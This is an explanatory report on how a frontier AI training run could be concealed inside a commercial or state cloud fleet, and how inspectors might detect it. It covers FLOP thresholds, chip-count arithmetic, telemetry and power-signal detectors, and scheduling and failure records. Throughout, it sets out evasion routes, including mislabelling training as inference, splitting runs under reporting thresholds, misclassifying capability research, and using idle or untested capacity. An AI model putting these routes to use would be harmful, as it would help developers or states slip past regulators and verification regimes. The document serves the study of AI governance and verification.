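# Hiding a frontier AI training run inside a commercial or state cloud fleet

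## What it would mean to hide a training run in a cloud

Developers produce an AI model through a training run, a long calculation that keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months. Large cloud companies and some states own fleets of such chips and also use them for many other kinds of work. Hiding a training run in a cloud means doing it on machines that everybody knows about, while the people who would want to know about the run mistake it for ordinary work, such as customers' computing jobs or a finished model answering questions.

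Hiding a training run in a known cloud is a different problem from hiding a data centre. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper on how rival states could check each other's AI work, separate the search for undeclared data centres from what they call compute accounting, which means checking that the declared jobs explain all the computing a known site could have done. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that known sites are easier to police because, if dangerous models come to need less computing, small secret sites will be hard to tell from ordinary buildings, while inspectors at a known site can still watch every chip. Their argument makes the strong assumption that inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips and the power to shut the whole site down. Those are terms designed for a treaty, and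 commercial clouds don't operate under them.

The question in its present form goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which describes a developer (the "Prover") who must convince a government or a foreign inspector (the "Verifier") that it has kept to agreed rules on training. The Prover is a "covert adversary", who will break a rule only if it can still look compliant. Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model in their memory, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records. Baker and colleagues later expanded this to six separate sources of evidence, and in 2026 researchers began to test individual detectors against people trying to fool them.

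### Training, inference and the machines they share

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips run the model over a batch of examples and measure its error. In the backward pass, they calculate how much each weight contributed to that error, and then they change every weight slightly to reduce it. The weights w become w − η∇L(w), where L is the error, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and η is a small step size. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a training step takes roughly three times as much as running the model over the same examples. A frontier training run, which produces a model near the best of its time,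 repeats these steps thousands or millions of times and takes about 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations on real numbers) in total.

No single chip could train a frontier model in a useful time, so many chips split each batch. They must then exchange their results before any of them can go on. Engineers call this synchronised exchange collective communication. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second, in which the machines draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they exchange data, and every step waits for the slowest chip.

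Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. It does not change the weights and has no backward pass. Requests arrive whenever users send them, and the serving software adds them to the batch or removes them at every step. As a result, the total load has no regular cycle, at least in the serving data centre that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. Inference also needs far less traffic between chips than training does.

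Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training steps adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The chips run the attempts, known as rollouts, as inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for audited accounts of how AI companies use their chips, puts rollouts under "internal inference", with evaluations and in-house coding agents. But California's law on frontier models adds computing for reinforcement learning to a model's training total. A company can therefore record chip-hours as inference that the law, on a natural reading, counts as training. Dean and Larsen address this by sorting the work a second time, by whether it helps make models more capable.

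The chips are accelerators built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend. A fleet is all the accelerators that one company or state body operates, across all its sites. The operator is the provider, and its tenants are the customers and internal teams that run jobs on the machines.

Some sites specialise in training or inference, but providers have a strong reason to let any machine take any job, because an idle accelerator earns nothing. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are built on that principle. Each has a single network that can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which suits the largest training runs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also describes a dedicated long-distance network that links the sites, so that the company can move different kinds of AI work among them as demand changes. Training itself now consists of several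 kinds of job with different requirements. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists pre-training (the long first stage on broad data), fine-tuning (shorter adjustment afterwards), reinforcement learning, evaluation and the generation of synthetic data. Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, described the aim as "a fungible fleet: infra that can serve any workload, anywhere" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World’s First AI Superfactory'*). An observer can therefore know what such a site is able to run without knowing which jobs it has run.

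### Who hides from whom

A tenant that wants to train a model without its cloud provider noticing controls very little. Rahman and Tajdari define this hider as someone who can change the software it runs, but not the host machine's operating system, the hardware, or the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among customers. The provider still has records of which machines the tenant held and for how long, how much data moved between them, and what the tenant paid. It also has telemetry, routine readings of things like power, temperature and memory use, which Nvidia's chips supply without slowing the job. The tenant can shift some of these readings by changing its program, but it cannot delete them. A provider that does not look into its customers' code and data has to infer training from such outward signs, while many other customers are running heavy, legitimate jobs.

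If the provider itself is the suspect, much of that evidence loses its value, because the provider keeps the records and decides which job logs to send to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari's detector, which reads telemetry, works against such an operator only if the hardware prevents the operator from switching off or falsifying readings at the chip and from feeding invented readings into the regulator's system. Kimpson and colleagues argue that chip logs, network taps and staff interviews all require trust in the operator's hardware or its people, and they prefer a power meter clamped around an incoming cable. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about network taps, which they envision as devices that both sides vet in advance, though they concede that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies. Some things remain outside the provider's control, including the energy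 that the computation uses and the memories of the staff who ran the job.

Observers are in an even worse position when the hider is a state. A government may own the fleet or direct the companies that do, and the domestic regulator then answers to the hider and can't act as an observer. The same may be true of the electricity company. Employees who could have reported a private provider to a regulator would now be informing on their own government, which is why Baker and colleagues treat protecting whistleblowers from state suppression as a separate design problem. Other states can count only on the intelligence they gather themselves and any sensors, interviews and inspections that an agreement grants them.

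Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent for such agreements. Under them, Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Without a comparable agreement on AI, there are no inspectors in the data centers, and governments have to rely mostly on intelligence. Baker and colleagues think that methods relying on people could begin with little preparation, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. They expect methods relying on chips and sensors to remain possible to circumvent until substantial further research is done.

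Kimpson and colleagues argue that an operator cannot freely reshape the power signal of a training run to hide it, because each distortion of the schedule slows the run, makes learning less efficient, or both. If so, staying hidden depends on whether the operator can tolerate these losses for the length of the run. A state with spare chips may accept losses that would make a hidden run pointless for a tenant paying by the hour.

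### Existence, size, purpose and owner

"Hiding a run" can mean several things, and a method that exposes one of them may be useless against another.

A training run is most completely hidden when observers believe that no training took place. Kimpson and colleagues simulate this case with a facility that declares a serving workload but runs training instead. This kind of concealment matters most where training is banned. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two goals that researchers have been pursuing. Inference-only verification would establish that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, which could support a coordinated pause on training. Training verification would let some training continue and check that it stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui considers training verification arguably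 the harder technical task. An inspector enforcing a limit has to measure the training, since some is expected, whereas any sign of training violates a pause.

A developer may therefore admit to a run but hide its size. It could report fewer operations than it performed, or split the job among accounts, sites or providers so that no part reaches a reporting threshold, a practice called compute structuring. Total size is hard to observe even when nobody is cheating, because the European and Californian thresholds both apply to a cumulative sum. In California that sum includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the operations that count toward the threshold may be spread over many jobs and months.

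Of the things a developer might hide about a training run, its purpose leaves the least physical evidence. Shavit observed that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware, and differ at most in code and data. A provider that openly trains models is expected to run large synchronised jobs, so it can hide the purpose of one by labelling it falsely. Dean and Larsen give an example of what an AI company might disclose, in which 64% of its computing goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle. If that kind of research were capped, the company could evade the cap by classifying a project as harmless research, without disguising its network traffic or power draw. Dean and Larsen count this misclassification among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because it can happen without explicit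 deception. Staff under pressure to meet a target may resolve doubtful cases in the company's favour.

Finally, a developer can hide whose training run it is. A tenant can rent under another organisation's name, and a developer can place work on machines outside the fleet it reports on. Dean and Larsen list external computing among their chief worries. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, accordingly divides the auditors' task into confirming the claimed use of the machines they can see and establishing that there is no use they can't see. Ownership also matters legally because duties fall on a particular developer. In California, the heavier duties apply only if that developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

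These distinctions limit what an inspector can prove with any one instrument. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their power meter detects a periodic schedule, not training itself. An inspector could not use it to learn whose model the machines were training, or why. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that the verifier can later require the operator to give an account of its jobs that matches the fingerprint. That would expose undeclared work, but the paper expressly does not address whether the declared work is permitted.

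### Why the law needs an answer

Several rules now apply to models based on how much computation was used to train them. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as having systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act covers the same models as the Californian law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP from October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025.

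These thresholds depend in the first place on developers coming forward.

 

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the drafters' reasoning, which assumes that developers learn this early because training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance. The Commission may also designate a model that nobody notified it of, but it must first become aware of the model, and a run that passed for customer traffic would give it little evidence.

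California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outside parties can verify which developers meet them.

The same point would matter more under proposals to slow AI development. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported in September 2026 that major developers had backed a call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow frontier work. Lifland argues that a company could evade nearly every scheme of this kind, including those with no mention of computing, by doing the prohibited work on machines that nobody effectively monitors.

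## How much of a provider's fleet a frontier run occupies

A training run that uses 1% of a provider's accelerators is easier to pass off as ordinary work than one that uses half of them. Developers seldom publish how many accelerators a run needs or how many the provider has. But a run's total FLOP gives a fair estimate of how many it needs, and analysts have estimated the size of providers' fleets from company accounts, power capacity and satellite images.

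### From operations to chips

A short formula gives the number of chips:

chips = total FLOP / (chip speed × utilisation × seconds)

Chip speed here means the manufacturer's rated number of operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the job actually achieves, and it stays well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, uses the same relation to convert a model's FLOP into chip-hours and then into dollars. It usually takes chip speed to be 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the rating of an Nvidia H100 for 16-bit arithmetic.

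Over 90 days, an H100 at 35% utilisation performs about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the Californian law begins to apply, therefore needs about 37,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would require about 186,000 chips on the same assumptions. As a rough check, xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* advertises a single interconnected cluster of 200,000 H100s. The two figures may be close partly by luck, since the 90 days and the 35% are assumptions, not measurements of that run.

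The number of chips depends heavily on utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training. The figure of 37,000 chips is at the efficient end of that range, and at 15% the same run needs 87,000. Reinforcement learning has lower utilization because much of it is inference. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% for it in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, 10^26 FLOP would occupy 130,000 chips for 90 days. A model that gets much of its training from reinforcement learning therefore takes up more of a fleet than its FLOP total suggests, but the legal thresholds are based only on FLOP. Lower numerical precision reduces the number of chips needed. At the speed Denain and Wu assume for 8-bit training, 10^26 FLOP needs only about 24,000 chips.

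A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. The 10^26 run takes about 80 million chip-hours, which could mean 37,000 chips for 90 days, 18,600 for 180 days or 9,200 for a year. A longer run occupies a smaller part of the fleet, but it gives observers more time to notice, and rivals may release better models in the meantime. If Kimpson and colleagues are right that distorting a run's power signal to disguise it slows the run down, the slowdown counts as lower utilisation in the formula. Halving utilisation doubles either the number of chips or the number of days needed.

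### Fleets and single sites

Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as 2.3 million H100s. Chips that are unusually fast at 8 bits compared with 16 bits count for more than they would contribute to a training run in 16-bit arithmetic.

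Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts the chips available to each developer, whoever owns them. It puts OpenAI at 1.74 million and Anthropic at 1.19 million at the end of 2025. The owner's total is the right comparison when a tenant hides a run from its provider. The developer's total is more useful when a developer hides one of its own runs from a regulator, because the run has to blend in with the developer's other work.

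The size of a provider's fleet doesn't by itself show how large a run it can host, because the fleet may be spread across dozens of sites. The chips in an ordinary large run exchange results at every step, so the run has to fit in one site or a few well-connected ones. At the end of 2025, the largest site Epoch AI had identified was Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 470,000 H100-equivalents. Meta's Prometheus site reached 760,000 in May 2026, and Colossus 2, owned by SpaceX since it took over xAI, has since overtaken both. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, China, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.16 million for Colossus 2.

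The table divides the chip counts from the formula, at 35% utilisation over 90 days, by these totals.

| Machines | H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP (3,700 chips) | 10^26 FLOP (37,000 chips) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (186,000 chips) | 10^27 FLOP (372,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, owned, end of 2025 | 5,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| OpenAI, used, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 0.2% | 2.1% | 11% | 21% |
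| Google DeepMind, used, end of 2025 | 1,583,000 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 12% | 23% |
| Anthropic, used, end of 2025 | 1,190,000 | 0.3% | 3.1% | 16% | 31% |
| New Carlisle, end of 2025 | 470,000 | 0.8% | 7.9% | 40% | 79% |
| Meta Prometheus, May 2026 | 760,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 24% | 49% |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | about 1,160,000 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 16% | 32% |

A run at the Californian threshold would occupy a small share of any of these companies' fleets, and one at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would occupy a negligible share. But a run the size of Grok 4's would take a ninth of all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, or two-fifths of what was then the largest site.

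Google has by far the largest fleet, and its biggest site in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025, at New Albany, Ohio, had about 210,000 H100-equivalents. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have taken under 4% of the fleet but almost 90% of that site. Epoch AI's list of sites is incomplete, and Google may well have larger ones or join several together. Still, a run at New Albany would have been easy to notice at the site, even though it could have been missed in the company's total.

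A run is harder to hide at a smaller provider because it takes up more of the fleet. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents at its site in Denton, Texas, in March 2026, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy more than a quarter of that capacity. A tenant who wants a larger fleet has few providers to choose from, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Meta had no cloud business.

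Estimates of fleet size are too imprecise to reveal a hidden run when compared with a company's declared work. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. The DeepMind interval spans 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for about forty runs of 10^26 FLOP. An inspector would need an actual inventory of the chips to find a hidden run this way.

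Fleets have also grown so fast that a run of fixed size now occupies a much smaller share of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million a year after that. The 37,000 chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would have been 36% of the first total, 10% of the second and 2% of the third. The record size for a single site has also doubled every seven months since August 2024. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

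Fleets have continued to grow in 2026, though Epoch AI has not yet published totals for the year. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in that quarter at nearly $10 billion. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might both quadruple their capacity during the year. If OpenAI did, it would finish 2026 with about 7 million H100-equivalents, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 0.5% of them.

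### Smaller runs, larger research programmes

If the largest runs grew as fast as the fleets, their share of the fleets would stay the same, and for a while they roughly did. Epoch AI estimates that the FLOP used in frontier runs historically grew by a factor of four to five a year, about as fast as OpenAI's computing capacity, but it has little data on closed models after early 2025.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that frontier runs are smaller than outsiders had assumed. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure covers pre-training, reinforcement learning and other later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these models include some that set new performance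 records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that many of the models took far less than 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer might in the future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. Based on the end-2025 figures, such a developer could produce each new model on about 3% of Anthropic's chips.

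This makes frontier training harder to detect by its size. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that this affects international agreements. Many of the proposed agreements assume that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, but unmonitored clusters may become large enough sooner than the proposals allow for.

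Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same discussion, is less sure, because "most" models can exclude the biggest. He thinks that Anthropic's top-end models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and he guesses that the next, larger model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. By the formula, a run of that size would occupy 557,000 chips for 90 days, nearly half of Colossus 2. These numbers are one commenter's inference, but the objection is sound. Kaplan's statement shows that a company can make very good models with runs that are easy to hide in a large fleet, but it does not show whether the company can make its best models that way. An agreement meant to stop the best models from advancing would have larger runs to look for than one meant to stop anybody from reaching last year's level.

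机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. A law with that threshold would cover models that are now exempt, but regulators would also have to deal with runs that need only 3,700 chips for three months. A company could easily fit such a run into its fleet, and an outsider could not detect it from the number of chips it occupies, so the law would depend more on honest reporting.

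Cheaper runs have not made chips less valuable to developers. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to the final runs that produced released models. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

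The Chinese figures rest on better financial data than OpenAI's, because both companies disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of training models released about a quarter later, because they reasoned that companies pay for the chips some months before a model comes out. They then ran 50,000 simulations, varying the utilisation, the price of a chip-hour and the less certain FLOP totals. MiniMax's result depends heavily on one family of video models, Hailuo. Without it, the company's share falls to 12.2%. That figure is too low because the researchers could remove Hailuo's training from the final runs but not its experiments from the research total.

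They caution that a share of spending is not the same as a share of FLOP. Chips sit idle between experiments, after failed jobs and while staff look for errors, so a dollar of research usually buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. This difference matters less for hiding a run than for applying a legal threshold, because a rented chip occupies part of the fleet and appears on the bill even when idle.

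An unreported run is easier to hide at a developer that already does research openly, because final runs take up a small share of its computing. In 2024, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on experiments, data and unreleased models for every dollar it spent on final runs. In 2025, about half of its computing went to research and development and the rest to serving users. If the 2024 proportion still held, all its final runs together took roughly 5% of its computing. Much of the other research is also training, at various scales, so an unreported run would resemble many of the jobs around it. Google and Meta also run other large jobs, because the systems that choose advertisements and posts are now often big models of the same general type as chatbots.

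A newcomer would have more to hide if it had to work out for itself how to train a frontier model, because it would need to conceal its experiments too. At the ratios above, the experiments and the final run together would be four to ten times the size of the final run alone, although the experiments come in smaller pieces that could be spread over many months.

A newcomer might need fewer experiments, because companies behind the frontier can read publications, study rivals' models or train on their outputs. MiniMax's higher share of final training is consistent with this, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, since it covers only three companies and has wide error margins. How large a secret programme must be, compared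 with its final run, is therefore still a guess. It probably depends more on what the staff already know than on anything an inspector could measure.

### Where the chips would come from

Even a run that takes only 2% of a fleet needs that share to be free. Large providers do not appear to publish how many of their chips are idle at a given hour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its computing among uses, but nothing comparable covers a whole commercial cloud. The best evidence on spare capacity is therefore indirect and comes mostly from prices.

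Cloud fleets appear to be nearly sold out. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that supply was tight and that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year. Anthropic had just agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from a direct competitor for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found later that month that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

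A chip that a customer has paid for may still sit idle. The idle periods that Denain and Wu describe in research work occur on reserved chips, so there can be many of them even in a market with no capacity left to sell. In Dean and Larsen's invented example of a company's accounts, 7% of the computing is idle. The same share of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would be 122,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three runs of 10^26 FLOP. But this idle time is scattered, with a few machines free for an hour in one place and a few overnight in another, and a synchronised run needs many chips in the same place at the same time. Gathering them would mean moving other people's jobs, which a provider can do but an ordinary tenant cannot.

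Serving capacity has a more regular kind of slack. A provider must have enough chips for its busiest hours, so some are underused in quiet ones. If half of OpenAI's 2025 computing went to serving, that would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents. A run confined to eight quiet hours a day would need three times as many chips as one that never stopped. For 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, that is about 111,000 chips, or an eighth of the serving chips every night, not counting time lost to stopping and restarting. Whether that many are free depends on how far demand drops, and companies short of serving capacity have reason to fill the quiet hours with paid work that can wait. Idle serving chips therefore look adequate on paper for a run near 10^26 FLOP, but a run five times larger would need well over half of the serving chips each night.

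New machines are a more plentiful source of compute. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. Google's 5 million would have included about a million not yet in service. Uninstalled chips can't train a model, but the backlog shows how quickly capacity arrives. OpenAI's supply grew by an average of 3,700 H100-equivalents a day during 2025, so ten days of growth would have been enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and fifty days of growth would have been enough for a run like Grok 4's.

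A provider decides when to declare a new hall ready for customers, and outsiders cannot easily tell a hall under test from one already at work. No customer would complain about losing capacity that has never appeared in the accounts. However, the time between the delivery of hardware and the first income from it is getting shorter. CoreWeave reported a gap of about three months in May 2025, and by late 2025 it was talking of weeks. A three-month run would outlast a delay of weeks, and the provider would then have to explain why expensive machines were earning nothing.

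The remaining option is to take chips from customers, which a provider can always do if it accepts the lost rent. Google says about half its AI computing goes to its cloud division, or some 2 million H100-equivalents if 4 million were running at the end of 2025. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2% of the cloud division's chips, and one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 9%. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, Google would lose $120 million to $240 million in rent on the smaller run and $600 million to $1.2 billion on the larger one. A large company could absorb the smaller loss, which is around 2% of what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure in a quarter.

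A tenant would have to pay these same prices. It has no idle stock, no serving fleet and no say over when new halls open, so it must order its chips in a market where even Anthropic had to turn to a rival. The 37,000 chips it needs may be less than 1% of Google's fleet, but the order would be worth well over $100 million, and the provider has other customers waiting for the same machines.

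## How a long training job appears in scheduling records

A frontier run can occupy a small share of a provider's fleet and still be by far the largest job in it. Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, runs a shared cluster of 155,410 GPUs for 81 of its departments. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses six months of the cluster's records, covering 14 million jobs. The largest generative-AI job used a little over 2,000 GPUs at once and about 800,000 GPU-hours in total, or about 0.1% of the cluster's capacity over the six months. A 10^26 FLOP run would need 80 million chip-hours, a hundred times as many, and a 10^25 FLOP run would need ten times as many. The records exclude the pre-training of the biggest models, which typically runs on dedicated clusters, so they show the ordinary work that would surround a hidden run in a shared cluster.

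Such comparisons are possible because the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, keeps an entry for every job. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes the entries at Acme, a data centre of Shanghai AI Laboratory. They contain the times of submission, start and end, the chips requested, the working directory and the final status. A dataset that Alibaba released in 2023 adds each machine's position in the network, so readers can tell which jobs ran on which GPUs and how those GPUs were connected. In Alibaba's newer records, users label their own jobs as training or inference, so the label is less reliable than the job's logged size, timing and location, which mislabelling does not change.

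### From reservation to restart

A large job first needs enough free machines close together. In Alibaba's cluster, each lowest-level network switch connects 256 to 512 GPUs, and Li and colleagues measured 27% more bandwidth for a common kind of collective communication when a job stayed under one switch. They also found that the cluster's spare Nvidia A100s could hold three 256-GPU jobs, but none if each job had to stay under one switch. A run with tens of thousands of chips has to span many switches, but it still needs large blocks of neighbouring machines, which the provider must reserve in advance or free up by moving other work.

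Reservations also affect how long other users wait. At Acme, the operators reserved most of the machines for pre-training, and the small jobs that evaluate models waited longest, although small jobs are usually the easiest to place.

The machines must also start together, which is called gang scheduling, so the log contains one start time for hundreds or thousands of chips. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice on two Meta clusters with 24,000 GPUs between them. Without a reservation, the need to start together causes long waits even for small jobs. *GFS* (2025) reports a median wait of 4.8 hours for eight-GPU tasks in a production cluster of 10,365 GPUs, 2.7 times the wait for single-GPU tasks.

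A long training run can appear in scheduling records as a chain of shorter jobs, so an observer who searched the log for one job lasting three months might find nothing. Meta's research clusters, for example, stop every job after seven days. Two of the Salamandra language models were trained on a shared cluster, one for 36 days and the other for 49. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the team had to submit a new job after every error, although the scheduler can link jobs so that the next one follows automatically. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a job on 1,000 GPUs that restarted so often that ten days of training consisted of 28 separate runs. To recognise a long run, an observer would have to connect successive jobs by their size, account, machines or working directory.

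While it runs, a training job regularly saves the model's state, so that a failure destroys only the work done since the last save. These saved states, or checkpoints, reach the storage system as short, heavy bursts of writing. Kokolis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the best interval between them:

interval = √(2w / (N × r))

Here w is the time one save takes, N is the number of servers and r is the rate at which each server fails. Larger jobs fail more often, so they should save more often. With a five-minute save and the failure rate of Meta's larger research cluster, the best interval between saves is about 33 minutes for 16,384 GPUs and 22 minutes for the 37,000 GPUs needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP. In practice, Meta's larger research jobs typically saved once an hour. Storage records may become less useful. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, now saves at every step, which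 slows training by less than 0.9%, and it spreads backup copies among the job's own machines so that a restart doesn't have to fetch them from remote storage.

After a failure, the scheduler's records depend on how much of the job it has to place again. *MoFa* (2025) distinguishes restarting the affected processes on the same machines, replacing only the faulty parts of the job, and assigning machines to the whole job afresh. Teams often keep spare machines to avoid reassigning the whole job. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 60 servers with four in reserve, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes one on 60 with three in reserve. When spares are available, the log may contain one long allocation in which a few machines change, instead of a series of new jobs.

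When a large job fails and restarts, it can leave traces in the job histories of unrelated users. Large jobs on Meta's research clusters usually have high priority, so the scheduler may stop smaller jobs to make room when a large one restarts. One 1,024-GPU job failed and returned to the queue 35 times, which caused 548 interruptions to other jobs.

### The Llama 3 failure record

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives an unusually full account of these events over 54 days of pre-training. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. At the reported speed of 400 trillion operations per second per chip, that many chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 54 days, which is between the European and Californian thresholds.

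The job stopped 466 times, or once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions for maintenance or changes to the job. Of the other 419, faulty GPUs caused 148, or 35% (the paper prints 30.1%, which does not match its count). Faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 72, software bugs 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned server maintenance 32. The job still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times, and automatic systems handled the rest.

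Other large runs have also been interrupted often. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) lists earlier cases, including one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs for the BLOOM model and more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 GPUs for Meta's OPT. Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, treat daily failures as certain above 10,000 GPUs. Some restarts are deliberate. Of the incidents ByteDance recorded across 778,135 training jobs in three months, 17% were manual restarts to change code or data.

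Failure rates have fallen, but a large run would still fail many times a day. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The equivalent rate is 3.8 unexpected interruptions for Llama 3 and 6.5 for Meta's larger research cluster. At these rates, a run on 37,000 chips, or about 4,600 servers, would fail 11 to 30 times a day, or 1,000 to 2,700 times in 90 days. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes.

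### How long frontier runs last

An Epoch AI researcher, commenting on the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, wrote that recent large runs, including Llama 3, often took up to 90 days. Epoch AI found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, based on 38 models that were among the five largest when they came out.

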